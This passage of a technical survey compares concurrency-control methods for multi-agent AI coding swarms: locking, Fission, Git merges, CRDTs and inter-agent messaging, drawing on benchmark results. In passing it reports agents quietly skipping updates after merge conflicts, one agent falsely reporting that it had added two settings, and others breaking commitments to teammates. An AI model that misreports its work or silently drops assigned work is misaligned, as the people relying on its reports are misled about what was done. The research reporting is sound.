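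| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial | 63.7 seconds, correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | Wrong judgment in 5% of trials | 32.8 seconds, correct |

Under two-phase locking, both agents in the canary task began by reading widely and so held many read locks. After about 16 seconds, each needed to write something the other had locked. The system stopped B and undid its work, and B had to wait for A to finish before restarting. Under optimistic control, B ran to the end before the system detected that A had changed three deployments B had read. B lost about 32 seconds of work, although only one of the three changes mattered.

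The developers chose pairs of agents that were almost certain to collide, so these figures don't show how often agents collide in ordinary use. By design, an agent that lost a deadlock also restarted with an empty context. It might have finished its second attempt faster if it had kept its notes. All the trials had two agents, so they don't show whether a high-numbered agent in a large swarm would spend most of its time answering notices.

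### Keeping half-finished work

Chroma, which sells a search database, solved the problem of slow restarts by giving up rollback. Robert Escriva describes its protocol, Fission, in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*. Chroma's agents read company data, including records of coding sessions, and add what they learn to a shared wiki. An agent can take several minutes to process a batch of data, search for relevant pages and update them.

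An agent takes an exclusive lock on a page when it first reads that page. To prevent deadlock, Fission uses a classical rule called wound-wait, which gives priority to the batch that arrived first. Suppose one agent has a batch from 10:00 and another has a batch from 10:05. If the 10:05 agent needs a page that the 10:00 agent has locked, it waits. If the 10:00 agent needs a page that the 10:05 agent has locked, Fission stops the 10:05 agent and releases its locks. Agents only wait for agents with older batches, so they can't end up waiting for each other in a circle. A stopped agent tries again with its batch's original arrival time, so its batch eventually becomes the oldest and gets priority.

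An ordinary database would undo the stopped agent's changes, but Fission keeps them. Escriva reasons that a fact doesn't become wrong because another agent needed the page. On the next attempt, the agent reads the wiki, sees which facts are already there and continues with the rest.

This gives up atomicity, the guarantee that all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. Each page still changes as a unit, but other agents can see the wiki with half of a batch missing. The design depends on the model to make its changes in a safe order, for example by writing a section before linking to it. Chroma gives its agents a to-do list to help with this. Fission doesn't lock search results, so one agent could probably conclude that no page on a topic exists while another is creating one.

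Escriva reports that about 39.7% of the agents that Fission stopped while they were waiting to read later went back to the page that had caused the conflict. Of the changes agents wrote on a retry after being stopped while waiting to write, 28.2% shared a beginning or an end with the contested page. These figures suggest that agents often return to contested work, but they don't show whether the finished wiki is correct or how many tokens Fission saves. Escriva reports no comparison with a version that rolls back, and Chroma is describing its own product.

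The evidence about what did not work is more specific. An earlier version used Git, and Escriva lists eight cases in which agents dropped an update after a conflict. In seven of them, the agent gave up because of repeated conflicts or outdated reads. In the other, the update was unnecessary. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." A version with separate read and write locks also led to more stopped agents than exclusive locks did. This fits the deadlocks in CoAgent's tests, which arose when agents holding read locks tried to write.

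### A study that favours locking

Khan judged the classical methods more favourably after repeating the three GPT-4o workloads with and without protection, in 100 sessions for each combination. The table shows how many sessions contained a stale read that led to a write.

| Method | Editing and review | Planning and execution | Sorting problem reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
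| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No workload had stale reads with locking, though planning and execution had none without it either. Khan also gave computer-checked proofs that the locking program always prevents stale reads. Khan recommends locking where a wasted inference would be worse than a missed contribution to the contested item.

In the 3% of sessions where snapshot isolation failed, one agent wrote a problem report and then revised it, while a second agent read the first version and passed on a judgment based on it without writing to the shared store. Khan's version of snapshot isolation missed this because it checked only agents that wrote something, and an agent that only reads can still mislead others through its messages.

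But agents can avoid every stale read and still fail to finish their work. If an agent couldn't get a lock, Khan's program silently dropped the agent's operation. In the editing workload, both locking and snapshot isolation discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session. The program still ran the model after a lock failed, so it discarded work that the model had done. CoAgent's tests, by contrast, counted a trial as correct only if both tasks had left the right final state.

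Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshot isolation was cheaper, with one measurable increase of about 8% in tokens on one workload. In a further experiment with more competition, each rejected commit cost about one repeated inference, and the extra cost stayed below 15% as long as no more than about 14% of commits failed. Khan therefore prefers serializable snapshot isolation when conflicts are rare or moderately common. (The main cost figures seem to come from the version with the gap, since Khan gives it the same 97% success rate on problem reports.)

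Khan also tested how often a stale read changes an agent's decision, by giving agents the current value instead and comparing their decisions. Reviewers changed their decision in all 43 cases, and agents resolving problem reports did so in 18 of 33. Editors did so in none of 100, because the text they wrote didn't depend on the value. This supports CoAgent's claim that many conflicts are harmless, but shows that the share of harmless conflicts depends heavily on the agent's job.

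### Why the recommendations differ

The three groups measured different units of work. Khan's agents read a value, produced one response and wrote it back, so a failed commit wasted one response. CoAgent's developers treated a whole multi-step task as one transaction, so a failure wasted every step. Chroma's batches also take minutes, but their parts are useful separately.

Conflict rates also differed. Almost every trial of optimistic control in CoAgent's tests ended in a restart, and at such rates Khan's measurements would also imply a large overhead. Khan's program found no stale reads of this kind in 600 MAST traces, whose agents rarely changed shared data that others had read. Teams whose agents work this way gain little from any of these methods.

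| Kind of work | Method that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short steps with few conflicts | Optimistic control | A retry repeats only one step |
| One contested item that a single agent can handle | A lock taken before the model starts | Other agents don't spend tokens on work that the system will reject |
| Long tasks on a live system with reversible actions | CoAgent's notices and repairs | Most of the work survives a conflict |
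| Adding separate facts to a shared collection | Fission | Unfinished work is still useful |
| Payments and messages | Holding the action until the end | Nothing can undo it |

A single system may need more than one method of concurrency control. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes ATCC, which learns when to switch between locking and optimistic control.

### Transactions for code

Fission doesn't suit code very well. A wiki with half of its new facts is still readable, but a program may not compile if an agent has renamed a function and updated only half of the calls. An agent can avoid this by adding the new function beside the old one, moving the calls one at a time and deleting the old function last. Every intermediate version then works, but the agent has to plan the steps.

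A different difficulty with locking code in advance is that agents don't know what they will need to change. After the small trial of Claim Plane, Nikolaev tested the system on 30 pairs of coding tasks, running each pair three times. Agents working in parallel without Claim Plane completed both tasks in 23.3% of runs, compared with 50.0% for agents using the strict version, which reserves everything an agent might change. But the strict version made agents take turns in 96.7% of runs, including nearly all those in which the tasks didn't conflict, and always making agents take turns also gave 50.0%.

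The flexible version reserved less and succeeded in only 22.2% of runs. It stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to edit code it hadn't declared. In 45 of these, the agent had named the right file but the wrong part of it.

Optimistic control works better on code if the harness checks each write instead of waiting for the end of the task. STORM, the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, keeps all agents in one workspace and records the version of every file an agent reads. It accepts the agent's write only if none of those files has changed since. Otherwise the agent receives the current file and a list of what changed, keeps its context and tries again, so it revises one edit instead of redoing the whole task.

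With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four workers, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of the tests on sixteen Python libraries, compared with 66.4% for a single agent and 63.8% for workers in separate worktrees. It cost more than four times as much as the single agent. With two other models, STORM passed more tests in total than the single agent but had a slightly lower average pass rate per library, so its advantage was mainly on the large libraries.

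STORM's check covers only files that an agent has read. In the earlier example, agent A writes a new file, main.py, that calls f_A, and agent B renames that function. If A finishes just before B's change, STORM accepts both writes, because B has never read main.py. The broken call then stays in the shared workspace until somebody runs the code.

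## What goes wrong when agents work on separate copies and merge later?

STORM checks an agent's information against the shared files at every write. In branch-and-merge work, each agent edits its own clone or worktree, and that check happens only when the agent merges its finished work and the harness tests the result. By then the agents have already done the conflicting work, and merging reveals only some of the conflicts.

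### How a three-way merge works

Suppose a line appears in agent A's version of a file but not in agent B's. A may have added it, or B may have deleted it, and the two versions alone don't show which. A three-way merge therefore compares both with their common ancestor, the last version that both copies share. If only one side changed a passage, or both made the same change, the merge keeps that change. If the two sides changed it differently, Git reports a textual conflict.

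| Line | Ancestor | Agent A | Agent B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `retries = 3` | `retries = 5` | `retries = 3` | `retries = 5` |
| 20 | `timeout = 30` | `timeout = 60` | `timeout = 10` | Conflict |

Perhaps A needed a longer timeout for large downloads, and B needed a shorter one because users complained about waiting. Neither value meets both needs, so the right solution may be two separate settings.

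Many real conflicts are simpler. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared 1,469 conflicting passages from agents' pull requests (proposals to merge a branch into a project) with the projects' final code. The final code matched the later request's version in 49.6% of passages, the earlier one's in 28.4%, and both versions together in 12.8%. In 23.8%, it matched none of these, so somebody had to write something new.

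Agents can often resolve merge conflicts themselves, as Carlini's did. But some of Chroma's agents gave up after repeated conflicts, and Cursor later gave the job to a neutral merge agent. A better merge tool helps little when the tasks clash. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents tasks that called for incompatible edits. With Claude Opus 4.8, adding a model to resolve conflicts raised joint success only from 14% to 16%.

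### A clean merge that fails

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example of a semantic conflict in a shop's price service. Agent A speeds up the service by keeping prices in a cache, a store of recent answers. A also changes the existing function for updating one price, so that it clears the old price from the cache. Meanwhile, agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once. Simplified, the code looks like this:

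```
# added by agent A
def price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = db[item]
    return cache[item]

# added by agent B
def set_many(new_prices):
    db.update(new_prices)

# after the merge
price("tea")             # 100
set_many({"tea": 80})
price("tea")             # still 100, should be 80
```

The agents edited different passages, so Git merges their changes without reporting a conflict. B's function was correct when B wrote it, because the code had no cache to clear.

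Some semantic conflicts are easier to find because the merged code doesn't compile. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) treats these build conflicts as a separate group. For example, one agent might add a required argument to a function while another adds a call without it. A compiler finds this at once, but the price error appears only in a test that reads a price, updates it in bulk and reads it again. Neither agent has a reason to write that test, since A doesn't know about bulk updates and B doesn't know about the cache.

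### How often do agents' changes conflict?

In the largest count of textual conflicts, *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 pull requests by five coding agents into their target branches. Of these, 27.67% had conflicts. The rate was about 15% for GitHub Copilot and 32% for OpenAI's Codex, which wrote more than two thirds of the requests. Requests that changed about two lines conflicted 9.9% of the time, compared with 32–33% for those that changed roughly 50 to 200 lines.

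This sample leaves out every pull request that a project had accepted, because Git doesn't preserve conflicts that people resolved before merging. Only about 15% of the requests in the original collection remained. Some of them may have stayed unmerged because of their conflicts, so the rate among all agent pull requests could be much lower. Ogenrwot and Businge have no matching figure for human programmers. (They cite an older study of Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but it counted different things.)

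Xu and colleagues came closer to the situation in a swarm by merging pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time, one pair from each project. The requests conflicted in 19.8% of pairs when the same product wrote both, and in 41.7% when different products did. The difference may have little to do with the products. Subramanian and colleagues later checked 60 projects that had both kinds of pair and found rates of 28.3% and 43.3%, a gap that could be due to chance.

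In 26.8% of the conflicts that Git reported, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted or moved. In another 15.1%, both agents had created the same file with different contents.

The requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they come from much older models, and nobody had coordinated the agents. Still, they show how quickly conflicts add up. Five branches form ten pairs. If each pair independently has a 19.8% chance of conflict, there will be about two conflicts on average, and only an 11% chance of none.

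### Conflicts between agents that edited different files

Giving agents different files doesn't always prevent textual conflicts. In a sample of 167 conflicts, Subramanian and colleagues found 79, or 47.3%, between pull requests that had no changed file in common. The cause was the age of the branches, as in this example:

1. On Monday, agent A starts a branch and edits config.py.
2. On Wednesday, somebody else changes the same lines of config.py on the shared branch.
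3. On Thursday, agent B starts a branch, which includes Wednesday's change, and edits only report.py.
4. Somebody merges A's branch with B's. Their common ancestor is Monday's version, and both branches have changed config.py since then, so Git reports a conflict in a file that B never edited.

The researchers tried to rebuild both agents' changes on the common ancestor, without the later history. They succeeded for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. A swarm can therefore avoid many such conflicts by starting its agents from the same commit.

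### How often does a clean merge hide a failure?

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark, STALE, to measure semantic conflicts. It runs the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the merged code, and counts a failure as a conflict only if the test passes with each change alone and fails after the merge. An earlier procedure had run only its own task's tests on each change but both tasks' tests on the merged code, so a bug already in one change could look like a conflict. Agents had also edited some of the tests. When the researchers fixed both problems, nearly all the apparent conflicts disappeared.

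The results depend almost entirely on where the tasks came from. One set consisted of 417 pairs of accepted pull requests to Django, a Python web framework, and agents did the two tasks in each pair separately. Merging caused one new failure in 834 runs.

For the other set, a script changed one of twelve existing Django functions by renaming it, adding a required argument or changing its return type, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that had to call the function. In one task, the script renamed phone2numeric, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits, and the agent wrote a function that cleaned up the number and then called phone2numeric by its old name. Merging caused a failure in 105 of 108 runs.

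Neither figure is an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The 97% rate is high because the script was designed to break something the agent had to use. The Django rate is biased low because reviewers had already accepted both changes in each pair, and the researchers removed pairs whose original changes conflicted textually. The Django result still suggests that ordinary neighbouring tasks don't often break each other in ways that a project's tests detect, because the agents wrote their own code and the original changes in each pair shared at least one file.

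To test how much better information would help, Xia and colleagues also used invented tasks in which a script changed up to four functions. When the script renamed functions or added arguments, agents that had not seen the changes produced one failure for every changed function, while agents that saw the finished edit before they started produced none. When the script changed the type of a function's result, even agents with full information averaged 0.13 failures per run.

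A message of about 130 tokens worked nearly as well as the edit itself, cutting the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04. On the twelve Django functions, such a message prevented failure in 89 of 108 runs (82%). In some of the other runs, the agent responded to the message about a required argument by editing the function itself, which caused a textual conflict. These messages described a finished change completely and correctly. An agent would rarely get such a message while its teammate is still working.

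### Are separate copies better than one shared workspace?

CAID, the system that Yang and colleagues cited as evidence for timing failures, comes from Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*. It combines private copies with a central manager:

1. The manager, itself an agent, works out which parts of the program depend on which others.
2. It assigns a part only when everything that part depends on is in the main branch.
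3. Each "engineer" agent works in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests and commits its work.
4. The manager merges the commit. If there is a textual conflict, the engineer fetches the main branch, resolves the conflict and submits the work again.
5. The manager updates its plan and assigns the next part.

Geng and Neubig compared this with a single agent and with a team sharing one workspace, where a manager told the engineers to keep to separate files. All three setups used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

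| Benchmark | One agent | Team in one workspace | Team in separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, two engineers | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite, four engineers | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce the main contributions of a research paper. GPT-5-mini scored the code, so the scores are less reliable than test results. In Commit0-Lite, agents write working Python libraries, which are scored with tests. Commit0-Lite also provides the file layout, which may be why instructions to stay apart worked better there. On PaperBench, the manager had to invent the layout from the paper, and separate worktrees made a larger difference.

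On PaperBench, the teams in separate worktrees cost twice as much as a single agent and took 15% longer. On Commit0-Lite, they cost more than four times as much and took 129% longer. The engineer agents worked in parallel, but their changes entered the main branch one at a time. Going from four engineers to eight lowered the score on Commit0-Lite.

Working on separate copies can't make up for a poor division of work, either. On a library called minitorch, the team passed 34.3% of the tests in a run where the manager assigned an engineer to autodiff.py, a file that many tests need, and 8.7% in a run where the manager never assigned that file.

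### Planning the edits and the merges in advance

In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) argues that teams should schedule around conflicts before anybody writes code. Muku's planner needs a list of the files each task will change and a list of the interfaces each task relies on. It puts tasks that change the same file into different batches and merges a task that changes an interface before the tasks that use that interface.

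Suppose task 1 changes a field in invoice.py from dollars to cents, task 2 writes a report that adds up that field, and task 3 also edits invoice.py. Tasks 1 and 2 can run at the same time because they change different files, but task 1 has to merge first, and the agent on task 2 needs to know that the field will be in cents. Task 3 goes into a later batch because it edits the same file as task 1.

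The benchmark, NP-Bench, compares this planner against a system that warns agents when a teammate's edit may affect them, and against no coordination. The merged code worked in all nine simulated scenarios with the planner, four with warnings and one without coordination. Muku also ran live agents on a task in which one agent renamed a money field and changed its unit while another computed a total. The table shows how often the merged program worked.

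| Model | Runs per method | No coordination | Warning | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

From the warning, the agents learned only that a teammate might be editing a certain file, and they kept using the old field. The planner gave them the new field's name and unit, so much of its advantage could come from this information rather than from the schedule, as in Xia and colleagues' experiments with messages. Muku, who developed the planner being tested, acknowledges that the test doesn't separate the two effects.

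Getting accurate lists is a harder problem. Muku wrote them by hand. If the lists are accurate and agents obey the planner, it prevents overlapping edits almost by definition. In a small test, all five agents obeyed it, and none touched a file that belonged to another. But Nikolaev's agents had to declare their own edits in advance, and they often named the right file but the wrong part of it.

Predicting which files a task will change from its description is also difficult. Subramanian and colleagues asked a language model which pairs of newly opened pull requests would end up changing a common file. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, the model ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining its predictions with other information about the requests raised this to 74%.

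### Which combinations should a swarm check first?

The number of branch pairs grows quickly as branches accumulate, and a hundred branches form 4,950 pairs. Subramanian and colleagues trained two statistical models to rank pairs by their risk of textual conflict, using the files each branch had changed and how far the branches had drifted apart. On projects new to the models, checking the riskiest third of pairs found 81% of the conflicts with one model and 83% with the other. A much simpler rule, which checks whether any file has changed on both branches since their common ancestor, ranked pairs almost as well.

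For textual conflicts, however, there is little reason to rank pairs. Git takes a median of 0.02 seconds to try a merge, so it can check all 4,950 pairs in a few minutes, and the researchers recommend checking every pair when the check is this fast.

Ranking would help more with builds and tests. If a project's tests take ten minutes, testing every pair takes 825 hours of computing, and testing a third of them takes 275. But the models were trained to predict textual conflicts, and nobody has shown that the pairs they flag are also likely to fail tests. A swarm can instead merge its branches one at a time and test after each merge. That takes only a hundred test runs, or about 17 hours, and also catches failures that occur only when three or more changes are combined. However, each branch has to wait for the one before it.

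### Data types that merge themselves

Conflict-free replicated data types, the CRDTs that Meiklejohn recommended, remove the separate merging step. Preguiça explains in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) that each agent can change its own copy without asking the others, and the changes spread to the other copies in the background.

The simplest example is a counter. If one agent adds 2 and another subtracts 1, the result is the same in either order, so the two operations commute. Suppose that every copy eventually applies every change, and that changes made at the same time always commute. Two copies may apply those changes in different orders, but swapping two neighbouring changes that commute doesn't affect the result. Enough swaps turn one order into the other, so the copies end up the same and no agent needs a lock.

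Text is harder because an insertion shifts everything after it. In Preguiça's example, two copies start with 012345. One agent inserts A before the 2, and another inserts B between the 3 and the 4, at position 4 (counting from zero). If the first copy, now 01A2345, also inserts B at position 4, it becomes 01A2B345, with B before the 3 instead of after it.

In *Designing a commutative replicated data type*, Shapiro and Preguiça (2007) solve this by giving each character a permanent identifier, with room for a new one between any two. If the original characters have the identifiers 0 to 5, A could get 1.5 and B could get 3.5. Sorting by identifier then produces 01A23B45 on every copy, whichever insertion arrives first. Their design uses positions in a tree instead of decimals, which would need unlimited precision. If two agents insert in the same gap, a fixed rule decides which insertion comes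 first in the text.

Identical copies can still contain a broken program. If A changes the earlier line `timeout = 30` by deleting the 30 and inserting 60, while B deletes it and inserts 10, both deletions and both insertions take effect, and every copy may now read `timeout = 6010`. Git would have reported a conflict for somebody to resolve. The price service would fail exactly as it did with Git. Shapiro and Preguiça point out that rules about a document's meaning need separate mechanisms, which do not commute.

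### CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested this approach with up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents editing one document at the same time. One agent wrote an outline with placeholders, which the others claimed and filled in. The agents could see each other's edits almost immediately, which should reduce stale reads.

To claim a placeholder, an agent wrote its name next to it, waited 50 milliseconds and checked whether its name was still there. If two agents wrote their names at once, a fixed rule determined which name stayed. Pugachev proves that only one agent can win, assuming that the copies agree by the time of the check. But Pugachev reports that updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive, and that 5% took more than 200. Two agents could therefore each see their own name and start on the same placeholder.

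The experiment consisted of 600 runs on six small web applications, half with agents working in parallel and half with the same system working sequentially.

| Application | Sequential time | Parallel time | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
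| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

Pugachev attributes the slowdowns to the extra code rather than to coordination, since parallel agents produced more characters per second on five of the six tasks. But getting twice as much code at a higher speed helps someone who wants a dashboard only if the extra code is useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also graded the programs, gave the parallel versions 25% more points for performance and 7.7% fewer for code quality. No human checked these grades, and the study did not test whether the programs worked.

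In CodeCRDT's tests, agents edited a shared live document, and their copies converged in every run without a failed merge. The dashboards built in parallel still averaged 1.91 compiler errors per 1,000 characters, or about 70 in a program of average length. Those built sequentially had even more, so merging can't be the only cause. Pugachev inspected 60 runs by hand and estimates that 5–10% had semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations. But the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which contradicts that estimate because any average of the two is at least 20%. CodeCRDT therefore doesn't provide a reliable rate of semantic conflicts, and it doesn't compare sharing a live document with working on separate branches.

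## Does letting agents send messages to each other prevent conflicts?

In Xia and colleagues' tests, short messages that the researchers wrote prevented most semantic conflicts. But agents that work at the same time have to write their own messages, often before the code exists. In the two main benchmarks that test this, messages raised success only a little or not at all. Agents did better when they took turns and, in one study, when the harness checked their agreements.

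### What the actor model guarantees

The actor model is a design for programs that share nothing and only exchange messages. Carl Hewitt, Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger published it in 1973, and Gul Agha developed it further in a 1985 dissertation. An actor is a program with a mailbox and private state that no other actor can read or change directly. It handles the messages in its mailbox one at a time. While handling a message, it can change its own state, send messages, create new actors and choose how to treat the next message.

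Suppose an actor stores a tea price of 100 and receives the messages "add 10" and "subtract 5". Because it handles them one at a time, neither update is lost, even without a lock, and the price ends at 105 in either order.

The guarantee covers only one message at a time, though. If another actor asks for the price, works out a new one and replies "set the price to 110", the stored price may have changed in between, and the lost update is back. Torres Lopez, Marr and colleagues (2017), in *A Study of Concurrency Bugs and Advanced Development Support for Actor-based Programs*, classify the bugs that programmers still have to prevent, including these:

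- Bad interleaving: an actor asks for a value twice and expects the same answer, but another message changes the value in between.
- Wrong order: a message arrives before its recipient is ready, as when a user clicks a button on a web page before the browser has loaded the button's code.
- Behavioral deadlock: actors wait for a message that nobody will send. They can still handle other messages, so this is harder to detect than an ordinary deadlock.
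- Inconsistent views: several actors have different versions of what should be the same data.

### How an agent's mailbox differs

In the actor model, programmers write code that defines how an actor responds to each kind of message. A message to a coding agent only adds text to its context, and the agent may then change its plan, misunderstand the message or carry on as before.

Messages to agents can also wait much longer than messages to actors. An actor can often handle a message in a fraction of a second, while a coding agent may work on its original instructions for an hour without reading new messages. Some harnesses insert new messages into the agent's next prompt, and others rely on the agent to run a command to fetch them. Either way, the agent may not see a message until after it has written the code the message is about.

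Finally, actors own their data. If two actors want to change the same value, both must send a request to its owner, which handles requests one at a time. Two coding agents usually edit their own copies of the same function and merge the results later, so messages supplement shared state rather than replace it.

### Two developers with separate requests

ParallACT, a benchmark by Mediratta and colleagues, simulates two developers who each give an agent a task in the same project without a common plan. It has 155 pairs of tasks from 11 open-source projects. One task in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing benchmark of real programming tasks. The researchers wrote the other task for 27 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote it for the remaining 128.

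In the 85 contradictory pairs, both tasks change the same code. For example, the automation tool Ansible has a function that checks whether a name is valid. One task replaces the function's rules so that it rejects non-English letters, and the other adds an option to accept names with dots, such as foo.bar. The two finished changes conflict, but a single function can satisfy both requests.

In the 70 complementary pairs, one agent's code depends on the other's. For example, one task in Vuls, a security scanner, is to recognize a type of network switch and output an identifier for the hardware. The other is to choose the right software identifiers based on that hardware.

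The researchers checked every pair by running known solutions. For a contradictory pair, each solution had to pass its own tests, both automatic ways of combining the two had to fail, and a joint solution written for the pair had to pass. For a complementary pair, each solution on its own had to fail the joint test, and the two combined had to pass it. A person also reviewed every pair. Because the researchers chose tasks that interact, the results show how well agents handle conflicts, but not how often conflicts occur.

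Claude Opus 4.8 ran on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Three open-weight models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families, ran on all 155 pairs in both Claude Code and Codex. The table shows how often the combined code met both requests. Costs are for Opus, relative to one agent doing both tasks, and the figure for contradictory pairs comes first.

| Arrangement | Opus, contradictory | Opus, complementary | Opus, cost | Open-weight average, contradictory | Open-weight average, complementary |
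|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 and 1.00 | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 and 1.12 | 60% | 71% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 and 1.14 | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, aware but without messages | 26% | 60% | 1.14 and 1.21 | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, free messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 and 1.43 | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, synchronized messages | 32% | 77% | 2.23 and 1.39 | 28% | 64% |
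| Parallel, messages and the partner's task | 56% | 83% | 2.74 and 1.31 | 48% | 71% |

In the synchronized-messages setup, agents were prompted to exchange plans before starting and to compare notes after every significant change. The figures are for a version in which each agent had its own inbox. When the agents wrote to a shared file instead, Opus scored 22% and 71%.

When Opus agents could exchange messages but weren't shown their partner's task, the only statistically significant gain was a rise in success on contradictory pairs from 16% to 32% (eight pairs to sixteen). This is weak evidence because it compares the best of four messaging setups with agents that didn't know about each other. The larger open-weight sample gives clearer evidence of a small benefit. Free messages raised success on contradictory pairs from 19% to 24% compared with agents that knew about each other but couldn't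 send messages, while the relative cost rose from 0.99 to 1.30.

The agents could usually do their own tasks. When each Opus agent had the tests for its own contradictory task, both agents' changes passed those tests 98% of the time, but the combined code succeeded on only 38% of pairs. A single agent with both sets of tests succeeded on 98%.

Knowing the partner's task helped most, but these agents were also told that somebody would merge their changes and that both requests had to work afterwards. They could also wait up to 90 seconds for a message. The prompts for ordinary messaging included none of this, so some of the improvement from 32% to 56% could come from clearer instructions.

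The results also depend on the merge method. A pair counted as a success if any of three methods worked: applying both sets of edits, merging with Git, or using a small model to resolve conflicts. With synchronized messages, Opus succeeded on 22% of contradictory pairs with Git and 32% with the merge model. For open-weight agents that didn't know about each other, the merge model raised success from 9% to 19%. Even with the merge model, no parallel arrangement in which agents weren't given their partner's task came close to the success rate of taking turns on contradictory pairs.

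### When did agents read their messages?

In ParallACT, agents had to run a command to read their messages. Mediratta and colleagues compared when Opus agents sent messages, read them and first edited code. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the content of the conversations, and its labels matched a person's in 90% of a sample of 30. These figures exclude agents that knew their partner's task, although the message counts may include them, since the researchers don't break those counts down.

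| Measurement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that sent their first message before editing | 79% | 88% |
| Messages that the recipient ever read | 67% | 68% |
| Messages read before the recipient's first edit | 21% | 23% |
| Messages that arrived after the recipient had finished | 29% | 27% |
| Conversations that reached a concrete agreement | 59% | 74% |
| Joint success with an agreement | 36% | 75% |
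| Joint success without an agreement | 24% | 57% |

Almost all the unread messages arrived after the recipient had finished, so agents rarely ignored messages they could have read. But they checked for new ones mainly at the start and end of their work. Nearly half of all messages reached an agent's context only after it had begun editing, when a new agreement could mean rewriting code.

On contradictory tasks, 61% of the runs with a concrete agreement still produced a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded. Some pairs agreed on a design, but then both agents edited the same function, using different variable names or quotation marks. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to its partner, or both avoided the disputed code.

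These agents had agreed on what to build but not on who would write it. When agents knew each other's tasks, they assigned the disputed code to one agent in 85% of the contradictory conversations, and merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs in which the disputed code had an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those in which it didn't, but only seven of the 48 runs had no owner, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Giving code an owner brings the agents closer to the actor model, in which only one actor can change a piece of data. In 15% of runs, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which loses the benefit of having two agents.

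### Broken promises in CooperBench

CooperBench, the earlier benchmark by Khatua and colleagues, has 652 pairs of features. Its harness puts each message into the recipient's next prompt, so messages don't go unread. The agents also know that they are working in parallel and that someone will merge their branches. They spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating.

The merge results help explain why messages reduced conflicts without raising overall success. With ordinary Git merges, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. When the researchers added a small merge model and a merge that keeps both sides' lines, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. Simple tools could apparently have resolved most of the conflicts that messages prevented.

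In one pair of tasks, two agents extended a function that groups items in a list. One had to add a case-sensitivity option, off by default, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The second agent wrongly reported that the case-sensitivity option was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

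Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are better at coordinating where to edit than what the code should do. Their prompt may have contributed to this, since it told agents to prevent merge conflicts and share exact line ranges but didn't ask them to agree on default values or behavior. But Destefanis and Aste found a similar problem with a different prompt. Ten teams of agents had to divide an eight-step calculation. All ten discussed whether to round after each step or only at the end, but none reached an agreement, and all ten failed. No agent was responsible for the decision, which lay between two agents' steps.

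Khatua and colleagues also read the records of 50 failed runs to find the causes:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent explained its work, and its partner acted as if that work didn't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Poor communication | 26% | Agents left out information or didn't answer questions |

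In one run, an agent promised to add two settings to a program and later reported that it had added both. After the merge, one was missing, and the tests failed. Its partner couldn't check the claim because the code was on another branch. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the actual function definition or code change into their messages, so the partner has some evidence.

The two benchmarks give different results on how well agents communicate. Khatua and colleagues describe vague, repetitive and incorrect messages, while Mediratta and colleagues found that 88% of contradictory conversations dealt with the code that mattered. The second study used newer models, which may explain the difference, but its tasks and prompts were different too. The broken commitments also look different. In ParallACT, agents often tried to do what they had agreed but still produced code that didn't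 fit together.

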